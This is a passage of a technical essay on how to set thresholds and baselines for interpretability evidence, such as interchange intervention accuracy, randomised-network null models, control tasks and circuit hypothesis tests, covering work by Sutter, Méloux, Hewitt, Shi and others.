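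None of this is a reason to prefer one threshold to another. In Asiaee's procedure, the user sets both the threshold and the confidence level. Asiaee ran it with thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and it would work just as well with 0.60. The user can at least choose the confidence level in a familiar way, by considering how serious a mistake would be. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score from establishing that an explanation captures the network's causal structure, and claims to have solved only the estimation problem. A researcher who follows the procedure can be 95 percent confident that a network scores above 0.90 on the declared swaps, but still needs another argument for why 0.90 is enough to say that the network implements the algorithm.

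## How the search for an alignment raises the score

Testing a learned alignment on fresh swaps removes the part of its score that is due to luck. It doesn't remove the part that is due to the flexibility of the alignment map. DAS searches only among rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. A researcher could let the search use any function that re-expresses the network's state and has an inverse. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of permitted alignment maps, the reported score is an estimate of

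$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\mathcal{V}} = \max_{\phi \in \mathcal{V}} \mathrm{IIA}(\phi)$$

where $\mathrm{IIA}(\phi)$ is the score under one particular map $\phi$. Adding maps to $\mathcal{V}$ can raise this maximum but never lower it. A threshold of 0.9 therefore means nothing until the researcher states which maps the search may use.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the search may use any invertible map, the maximum score is 100 percent for every algorithm that solves the task, almost regardless of what the network does internally.

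### Any algorithm fits any network that solves the task

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. No two inputs put a layer of the network into the same state. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers (the usual design for language models) with random weights. They also found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network.
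3. At every layer, there is some state from which the network gives each possible answer, without a tie. Some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems to be rare in practice.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
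5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

None of these assumptions concerns the steps by which the network reaches its answers.

The proof constructs an alignment map explicitly, shown here for a single layer and an algorithm with one intermediate variable. One can list the inputs, and therefore the states they produce in the layer, but there are too many real numbers to list. The map can therefore give every state new coordinates, each of which uniquely identifies the whole state on its own. By the second assumption, each coordinate then also identifies the whole input. The first coordinate can stand for the variable, because one can decode the input from it and compute the variable from the input.

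Swapping the first coordinate between two different inputs puts the source's code in first place and leaves the base's code everywhere else, a combination that no real input produces. The map's inverse has to turn this combination into activations, but nothing so far determines which ones. The proof can therefore use a state from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. There are enough such states for each combination to have a different one, so the map stays invertible. For a larger algorithm, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer and uses the spare neuron to carry the earlier variables forward.

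In the network that adds three digits, the swap from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) was supposed to distinguish between procedures. With an unrestricted map, a researcher who believes that the network first computes a + b can use an inverse that sends the mixed coordinates to a state with the output 12. A researcher who believes that it first computes b + c can use another inverse that sends them to a state with the output 13. Both hypotheses get a perfect score on the same network because the inverse of each alignment map supplies the output that is correct under that hypothesis for every possible swap.

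Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting. It also relies on real numbers with unlimited precision, which computers don't have, and it gives no method for finding the map from data. They call the practical problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who permit only linear maps may miss variables that the network represents non-linearly, but if they permit every map, they can confirm any algorithm. Nobody has a principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

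### Perfect scores on untrained networks

To see whether gradient descent can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so the search is just for the best group of neurons. The linear map is the rotation from DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network, a small neural network that can also be run backwards. They computed the scores on swaps that the search hadn't used.

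Their first task was hierarchical equality, with a three-layer network like the one in the 2023 paper on DAS. As in that paper, the linear map scored much worse in the third layer than in the first. The non-linear map scored nearly perfectly in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the third layer no longer represents the two equalities, while one who used the non-linear map would conclude that it still represents both. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement between an algorithm and a re-expressed network doesn't settle where the network represents each variable.

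When the search was run on a network with random weights, which had never learned the task, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

Sutter and colleagues also tested a more realistic task, the "Mary and John" sentences, on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is Juana. Replacing the variable's value with the value from an ABAB sentence should change the answer to Kristi. The four models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest ever learned the task. Yet with the non-linear map, the researchers found a perfect alignment for randomly initialised models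 of all four sizes.

Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped, because the untrained models scored 100 percent. Requiring good accuracy on ordinary inputs before measuring IIA would have excluded them. If the base and source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing under any invertible map, and an untrained model gives the same useless answer as it does without the swap. Exact abstraction is therefore impossible, but a random sample almost never pairs a sentence with itself, so the score rarely reflects this. The accuracy requirement doesn't exclude a network that solves the task by a different algorithm, which is the case that interchange interventions are supposed to detect.

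The scores during training were more informative. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100 percent at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. The linear map came close only when the model was fully trained, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy. This suggests that the linear map is measuring something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but write that they can't justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the map itself may have learned part of the task.

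Flexible maps can also score too low. For hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else at the end. The theorem implies that a perfect alignment should exist if its assumptions hold, but the score stayed near 50 percent with all three maps. The reversible network could fit over 99 percent of the swaps when it trained on 1,000 of them, but never more than 55 percent of the full set of 1.28 million. The trained network seems to preserve the identity of the first object only in tiny differences between states, which the map had trouble separating. In the Pythia experiments, the search sometimes made no progress for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly, and it found no alignment for one of five training runs of the largest model. A score below the threshold might therefore only mean that the search was too weak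 or stopped too early.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier about what it takes for a physical object to compute. Shagrir's *computation implementation cognition* summarises Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them). John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, a word processor.

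Putnam's argument requires only that we can choose labels freely. A rock passes through a long series of slightly different physical states. If an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, A, we can label the rock's first state A, its second B, and its third and fourth A, and the rock has then gone through the same sequence. The online essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* objects that a list of consecutive integers would work just as well as the rock, because the labels only list the steps of the computation.

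Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. His own account requires the system to satisfy counterfactuals, so it must also do what the automaton would have done from other states and with other inputs. The labels on the rock cover only the run that happened. Chalmers also divides the automaton's state into components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and these parts must affect each other as the automaton's rules require. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system implements an automaton's execution trace, which is the record of a single run.

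The alignment in the theorem passes every interchange intervention test. For each base and each source, the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The tests therefore don't rule out this alignment, even though they check what the network would do if one of its variables had a different value, and so seem to enforce Chalmers's requirement. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, which probably also affects earlier causal accounts of implementation.

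I think that Chalmers's demand for separate parts holds up better than his demand for counterfactuals.

In the proof, every new coordinate depends on all the neurons in its layer, so no physical part of the network corresponds to the variable alone. The construction fails if the parts have to be groups of neurons. But that requirement also excludes the rotations in DAS, without which the equality network of 2023 would have scored far lower. Anyone who wants to accept the rotations and reject the theorem's map has to say which ways of re-expressing a network yield genuine parts, which is the same as saying which alignment maps to permit.

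The theorem is also narrower than Putnam's claim, because it covers only networks that already solve the task. It doesn't imply that a wall runs WordStar. Even an extreme view about implementation can allow informative claims. *Computation in Context* (2024) argues that whether a system implements a given computation is a substantial question once the context has fixed a way of regarding the system. Stating the permitted maps in advance likewise fixes a way of regarding a network.

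Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence that a network implements every algorithm that some invertible map aligns with it, but they think most of these implementations explain little. They illustrate the problem with a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes the answer in one step. The circuit also has a variable that records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. One can define a new variable that is true when this unused record agrees with the final answer. The new variable is true exactly when the second pair matches, so it and the unused record correspond to the two variables of the natural algorithm. Swapping the values of these two variables has all the predicted effects, although the circuit never combines two separate comparisons.

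Many people would deny that this circuit implements the two-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues attribute that intuition to our idea that a good explanation should help predict what a system will do in new situations. They also write that Sutter's group found the maps very hard to identify and couldn't learn them even with reversible networks. That is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object. Sutter's group did find nearly perfect alignments for the other algorithms using reversible networks.

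### Restricting the search to linear maps

The most common remedy is to permit only linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. One reason, besides convenience, is that each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract. If only a complicated function can extract the information, the network may have no way to use it.

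Whether networks represent all their variables linearly is an open question. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position. They knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as evidence of non-linear representation, whereas Geiger and colleagues seem to count it as a linear feature with more than one dimension. A rotation that reserves two coordinates could pick out the plane of the circle, so a claim that a representation is linear needs to define "linear".

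A more serious problem is that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, begin with a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". They imagine adding a neuron that records the gender of the subject and has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose that this neuron is at −2 for "the man" and +2 for "the woman", and that the model writes "are" when another coordinate is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so that coordinate is at −1 for both:

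| | Gender neuron | Number coordinate | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man (base) | −2 | −1 | is |
| The woman (source) | 2 | −1 | is |
| The man, after the swap | 0 | 1 | are |

The last row shows the result of swapping along the direction halfway between the two axes. The two sentences differ only in gender, but the swap turns half of that difference into a change in number. It looks as if the model has a variable that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

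A rotation has to use the same direction to read the variable from the source and to write it into the base. A general linear map can read along one direction, write along another and stretch the result, which makes the trick easier. Sutter and colleagues prove that it works whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another direction steers the output, and

$$w \cdot \frac{m + t}{2d} < g$$

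The fraction is the amount of stretching needed. Inputs from different groups differ by at least $2d$ along the separating direction. Along the steering direction, ordinary states lie at most $m$ from zero and the output changes at a threshold $t$, so a swap between groups may have to move the state by as much as $m + t$. The same stretching magnifies differences within a group, which are at most $w$. After stretching, the differences must stay below $g$, the smallest distance between an ordinary state and the steering threshold, or swaps within a group would also change the output. The paper proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

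Nobody would seriously propose the gender algorithm, and a model that writes "the woman is" doesn't match it on ordinary inputs. The paper's second example is more worrying. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99 percent of two-digit additions correctly, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry variable with the second's should give 81. Earlier work had failed to align this variable using rotations. When Sutter and colleagues added a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates, swaps changed the answers as predicted with high accuracy on sums the search hadn't used.

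Further tests suggested that the alignment was spurious. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. The two directions could line up for a variable that the model does use, the grammatical number of a subject. When the researchers deleted both dimensions, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average, with a spread of 0.13, so the two dimensions might matter slightly. The paper notes that other parts of the model could also have compensated for the loss. Still, it would be hard to claim from these results that addition depends on this variable.

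### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued in 2024 about a related problem in subspace patching, which means swapping only some directions of a network's state. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that combines two directions at right angles. The first varies with the input, but later layers don't use it. The second could change the output but is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary between inputs. Swapping along a direction between the two uses the variation in the first to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues considered such alignments unfaithful because they exploit directions that the network doesn't use.

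Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can also lie partly along ignored directions. The adding network with two neurons shows why this is plausible. Its output layer computes $0.6h_1 + 0.2h_2$, so it ignores any change that raises $h_1$ by 1 and lowers $h_2$ by 3. The correct swap of S moved the activations from (9, 3) to (15, 15), a change of (6, 12). This change splits into two parts of equal length:

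$$(6, 12) = (9, 3) + (-3, 9)$$

The first part raises the output from 6 to 12. The second part, which is half of the swap, has no effect because it goes into a direction that the output layer ignores. Yet the network does pass on a + b, so the use of an ignored direction isn't enough to show that an alignment is spurious.

A more useful check is whether the part of the change that affects the output varies with the variable when the network runs normally. In the adding network it does, because $0.6h_1 + 0.2h_2$ equals S + c on every input. In the illusion it doesn't, and the number coordinate doesn't vary between "the man" and "the woman" either. This check can still mislead when two unrelated quantities happen to vary together in the data. But it needs no further interventions, and a high IIA doesn't make it redundant.

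### Charging for complexity

One could penalise complicated maps instead of banning them. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes, because a sufficiently powerful probe can also learn a task by itself. Proposals included testing how much a probe can memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the total length of a description, but none of them settled the debate.

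The last proposal is the easiest to turn into a rule. Count the bits needed to describe the map, add the bits needed to correct its wrong predictions, and prefer the map with the lowest total:

$$\text{cost}(\phi) = \text{bits}(\phi) + \text{bits}(\text{corrections} \mid \phi)$$

Suppose that a task has two possible answers and the researcher tests 10,000 swaps. The corrections take about 4,700 bits at an IIA of 0.9 and none at 1.0. A more complex map that raises the score from 0.9 to 1.0 is therefore worth using if its description is less than about 4,700 bits longer. With a million swaps, the limit rises to about 470,000 bits. Researchers can generate as many swaps as they like, so how much added complexity a given improvement justifies depends on an arbitrary choice.

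This rule penalises a lookup table like the one in the theorem, because the table needs a new entry for every new pair of inputs. It is less effective against the alignments with untrained Pythia models. Those maps had a fixed size and worked on sentences that the search hadn't used, so with enough swaps their benefit would outweigh the penalty. The carry variable is even harder to exclude, because the extra linear map on two coordinates adds only four numbers to the rotation.

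A researcher who plots accuracy against the complexity of the map doesn't have to decide how heavily to penalize complexity. For Pythia, such a plot shows that simpler maps become sufficient as training proceeds, which is evidence that training changed something relevant. Using that evidence requires a comparison with untrained networks. The result is also a curve, so a researcher who wants a yes or no answer has to choose a maximum complexity as well as a minimum score.

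### Demanding that the alignment generalise

An alignment that has memorised its training swaps should fail on swaps that are different enough. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the largest model, using entirely different names. They could no longer align the untrained model, even with complex maps. The trained model still had a perfect score with the non-linear map and a fairly high one with the linear map.

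The main text of their paper reports only that the alignment fails to generalise to new names, but the appendix shows that it fails only for the untrained model. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, even though the alignment maps weren't restricted to linear ones. The experiment covered only one task and one model size, and accuracy on ordinary inputs would also have distinguished the two models. A harder test would use two trained models that solve the task by different algorithms.

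Geiger and colleagues also rely mainly on generalisation. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the same procedure should work with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. For a language model that judges whether a price lies within a range, they suggest changing the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on such variants. A map that doesn't reflect how the network works would probably fail here, because nothing in the network would ensure that the new inputs produced states that fit the map.

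Testing an alignment on new inputs is less useful for detecting parasite features. The alignment for the carry variable worked on held-out sums, and the one in the gender example should work for nouns that the search never used. A direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects in general will also separate new ones, and the direction that makes verbs plural doesn't depend on the noun. Such an alignment correctly predicts the effects of new swaps but is wrong about what the network does without intervention. Detecting it takes other evidence, such as deleting the directions and measuring whether the network still solves the task.

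## Thresholds set by comparison with random networks and random circuits

Sutter and colleagues measured how much a flexible search can achieve by running it on networks that had never learned the task. Other researchers propose making this kind of comparison standard, so that a score counts as evidence for an algorithm only if it is clearly higher than the scores the same analysis produces on systems without the algorithm. Researchers would then measure the threshold in each experiment instead of using a fixed number such as 0.9. A fixed number can be too low, as with Asiaee's randomly pruned network, which passed 0.90.

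### How the randomised-network test works

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turned the comparison into a formal test. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. For a claim about an algorithm, the test has four steps:

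1. Choose a null model, a system that lacks the algorithm. The simplest choice is a randomised network, which has the same architecture as the trained network but new random weights.
2. Draw a number B of these null models and repeat the whole analysis on each, including the search for an alignment.
3. Collect the B scores.
4. Count how many of them are at least as high as the trained network's score, and compute a p-value.

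The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null scores} \ge \text{trained network's score}\}}{B + 1}$$

If the trained network were a draw from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 scores, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). With 19 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/20, and the trained network has to score higher than all 19 to reach the usual significance level of 0.05. With 100, it can reach that level even if four of them score higher. Whatever B is, a system that is a draw from the null models has at most a 5 percent chance of passing at this level. A larger B allows smaller p-values and makes real differences easier to detect.

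Suppose that a trained network has an IIA of 0.93 with DAS, and that 19 randomised networks score between 0.48 and 0.61 when DAS is run separately on each. The p-value is 0.05. If the researcher switches to a more flexible alignment map and three of the randomised networks reach 0.93, the p-value rises to 0.20, and the same score no longer passes. Untrained Pythia models reached 100 percent with a non-linear map. Ties count against the trained model, so the p-value in that case would be 1.

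The researcher should repeat the search for each null model. If they reused the rotation learned on the trained network, the randomised networks would probably score badly, and part of the difference would be due only to the search. Wu and colleagues measured their floors for Alpaca with a random rotation and no search, so those floors would be too low for this purpose. The same applies to other choices, so a researcher who reports the best of several layers, for example, should also take the best layer of each randomised network.

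### Results on BERT and Pythia

Méloux and colleagues note that researchers usually report IIA as a single number, without a null model or a measure of uncertainty. They haven't tried the test on IIA themselves. Their three experiments all use probes, but they show how much a finding can shrink when it is compared with a randomised network instead of with guessing.

For the first, they trained linear probes to predict from BERT's internal state whether each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative, using every layer of BERT and 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the randomised copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

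The second experiment used 500 sentences and probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. This time the trained model did beat the randomised copies, but only in its middle layers, and by much less than it beat a simple baseline. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. A word's identity is already strong evidence of its part of speech, and this information survives a pass through random layers, so the comparison measures only what training has added.

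In the third experiment, probes used the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent words when they enter the network) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. That share fell to about 38 percent by the last layer of the randomised networks, but rose slightly in the trained one. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones.

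According to Appendix A, which describes these experiments, no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if one randomises all the weights. That claim is too strong, since one in 20 randomised networks would still pass at a significance level of 0.05. Testing many layers produces more false positives. The experiments used a version of BERT with 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about 0.004 for each layer. Reaching that would take 239 null models, because 100 can't produce a p-value below 0.0099. The appendix describes no such correction, although the original salmon result was caused by the lack of one.

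### What to randomise

A p-value only says how unusual the trained network is compared with the chosen null model. Méloux and colleagues list several alternatives to full randomisation and ask researchers to report which one they used. The alternatives differ in what they leave intact, and so in what a pass would show:

| Null model | What it keeps | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture | Training raised the score |
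| One block of layers reinitialised | Everything learned elsewhere | What this block learned raised the score |
| One layer's state randomly rotated | All the information in the layer | The network's own axes matter |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training raised the score |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | The analysis doesn't fit random labels equally well |

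Random rotations are a sensible comparison for a claim about single neurons but a poor one for DAS, which can learn to undo them. If the researcher rotates a layer's state for the analysis and rotates it back before the network continues, DAS can find the same alignment in the new coordinates, so the trained network can't score higher than its null models, whatever algorithm it runs. If the network instead continues from the rotated state, its later layers receive scrambled input, and the null model is a damaged network.

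If partly trained checkpoints serve as the baseline, the choice of checkpoint largely sets the threshold. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, the score with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, so an early checkpoint would be easy to beat and a late one difficult. Checkpoints from a single training run also aren't independent draws, which makes a p-value based on them hard to interpret.

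One can also shuffle the labels before training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applies this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network. The researchers trained networks until they matched the shuffled labels on over 95 percent of the training images, which they could do only by memorising them. An analyst could have mistaken some of the resulting maps for explanations of a normal network. A network that has memorised its answers could also serve as a null model for claims about algorithms, but if it was trained on shuffled sums, it will disagree with the adding algorithm on ordinary inputs and get a low IIA for that reason alone.

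Other fields have the same difficulty. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (2024) warns that such comparisons depend heavily on how well the null model suits the hypothesis, and that nobody knows what a biologically meaningful null model of the brain would look like. Researchers who study artificial networks can at least build any null model they can describe. Méloux and colleagues add that several of their null models take no more computation than a single run of the network and need no retraining, though with DAS each would still need its own search.

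### Control tasks

Researchers studying probes had already used the idea of shuffling labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and replaced the real task with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 tags in the real task. A word kept its label wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the control task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

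They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on its first layer got 97.2 percent of the real tags right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5. The more complex probe learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity can also reveal a difference that a comparison with a random network misses. These are the results for linear probes on both layers of ELMo and on an untrained network that receives the same word vectors:

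| Network state | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is hardly more accurate than one on the untrained network, and the more complex probe is slightly less accurate there (97.0 against 97.1). The second layer may still have learned something about parts of speech. Individual words are harder to identify from it, so a probe there has to get its accuracy from something else. A trained network can therefore score no higher than a random one even though the two reach that score in different ways.

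Later researchers criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble natural language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe. It reports that this accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. The trained model evidently makes words easier to memorise, so selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe.

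Researchers still use control tasks, and now sometimes tailor them to a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the labels among states at the same position to check whether its probes were predicting success merely by recognising that position. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

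Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, brought control tasks to interchange interventions. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, such as making a model continue "The author near the senators" with "are" by swapping in part of its state from "The authors near the senators". Each method proposes one direction in the model's state along which to swap. The score is the logarithm of how far the swap shifts the odds from the original answer to the other one, so zero means no effect. DAS won easily. But Arora and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that it can make a model follow arbitrary rules. They therefore also reported selectivity, which adjusts for how well each method does on an arbitrary mapping:

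| Pythia model | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS has about three times the raw effect of a linear probe on the largest model, but the probe has higher selectivity on every model with at least 160 million parameters. *CausalGym* states in its abstract that DAS outperforms the other methods, which is true only of the raw effect. A threshold on the raw effect would favour the method with the most powerful search. A threshold on selectivity corrects for this, but someone still has to choose the arbitrary task and decide how much selectivity is enough.

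### Shi and colleagues' tests of six circuits

A researcher can also compare a circuit with random parts of the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this for six circuits. Two were in small networks that a compiler had built from known programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes how often a symbol occurs. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Two of these were in GPT-2, one for the "Mary and John" sentences and one for completing a year. The other two were in very small language models. One continues a pattern from earlier in the text (as in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the answer is "ley"), and the other predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

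Shi and colleagues' three strict tests describe an ideal circuit. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit performs as well as the full model. On a random input, each should be about equally likely to outperform the other, and the researchers accepted a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for the circuit. The independence test checks whether anything outside the circuit contributes to the task. After the researchers knock out the circuit, the remaining model's score on an input should have no statistical relation to the full model's score.

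The minimality test looks for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. Removing a connection from the original circuit should change the score more than removing a random one does in over 90 percent of these trials. The circuit fails if there is statistically significant evidence that any connection falls short, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections.

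In all three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a circuit passes if the data give no reason to reject it. (The caption of the results table says the opposite about its tick marks, but the text and the p-values show that a tick means a pass.) The results were:

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where it beats the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
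|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass, by design | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Continuing a pattern | Fail (0.03) | Pass (0.67) | Pass |
| "Mary and John" | Fail (0.24) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Completing a year | Fail (0.07) | Fail (0.00) | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail (0.10) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

The compiled circuits match their models exactly, so neither outperforms the other and the equivalence test doesn't apply. Shi and colleagues count them as passing because the circuits' equivalence is built in. They report in the main text that the Python circuit passes the minimality test, but in an appendix they report that it fails and that fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from random ones.

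A circuit can also pass a test because the researchers had too little data to find a fault. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. The pattern circuit is the only discovered circuit that passed the independence test, and its dataset had just 40 sequences of text, so the pass may partly reflect a lack of data.

Shi and colleagues' two flexible tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits, which they built by adding random paths through the model until they reached a chosen size. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour better than the random circuits do. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness score of 0.2 for the "Mary and John" circuit, which was hard to interpret without such a comparison. The partial necessity test checks whether knocking out the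 circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one. To pass, a circuit has to do better than a chosen proportion of the random circuits. Shi and colleagues set this proportion, called the quantile, at 0.9 and used a significance level of 0.05.

The discovered circuits did much better on these tests. The two in GPT-2 were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30 percent. Knocking out any of the four did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, only the Python circuit failed this test.

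Shi and colleagues report a result that casts doubt on the necessity test. When they replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out either GPT-2 circuit alone. This didn't happen when they set activations to zero. They conclude that damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit by.

The "Mary and John" circuit therefore failed every strict test and passed every flexible one. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20 percent of its connections, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little loss of faithfulness. They conclude that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks". Passing all five tests would show only which part of the network does the task, not which algorithm it uses.

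### Meehl's objection

A trained network is far from random even if it runs a different algorithm from the one proposed. Suppose a researcher believes that a group of neurons in the adding network carries a + b, but it carries only a. With random digits, the output after a swap will match the prediction whenever both inputs have the same b, which is 10 percent of the time. Suppose every randomised network always gives the same answer. The best fixed answers are 13 and 14, and each matches 7.5 percent of the predictions. With 100 swaps per network, chance could easily hide this difference. With 10,000, the trained network will almost certainly beat all 19 randomised ones and get a p-value of 0.05, although the hypothesis is false and 90 percent of the swaps failed.

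Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, described the same problem in psychology. Physical theories usually predict a number, so a more precise experiment makes a wrong theory less likely to pass. Psychologists usually predicted only that two groups would differ in a certain direction. Two groups are almost never exactly alike, so a sufficiently precise experiment will nearly always find a difference, and a theory with no merit has about an even chance of predicting its direction. A successful prediction is therefore weak evidence for the theory, and the evidence gets weaker as the experiment becomes more precise. A statistics blogger who returned to the paper in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) reports having missed this point.

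For interchange interventions, the chance that a wrong hypothesis passes is probably well above one half. The trained network and the proposed algorithm both solve the task, so they are likely to agree more often than a random network and the algorithm would. In Wu and colleagues' results for Alpaca, all four algorithms beat the random baseline, including the two that they called inaccurate. This is consistent with that expectation, although they randomised the rotation and not the network.

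Meehl's distinction also applies to Shi and colleagues' tests. In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is the claim itself, so more data makes a false claim more likely to fail, as in physics. In the flexible tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit does no better than a given share of random circuits, so more data makes it easier for a moderately good circuit to pass. But the researcher still has to choose a threshold for the strict tests. A discovered circuit is unlikely to match its model exactly, so with enough data it will fail unless the researcher allows some tolerance. Shi and colleagues' tolerance is the range 0.4 to 0.6, which they present as the user's choice.

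*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* similarly objects that many analyses in brain research test speculative new models against weak null models. It argues that science progresses by comparing models with stronger and stronger alternatives.

### Quantiles and significance levels

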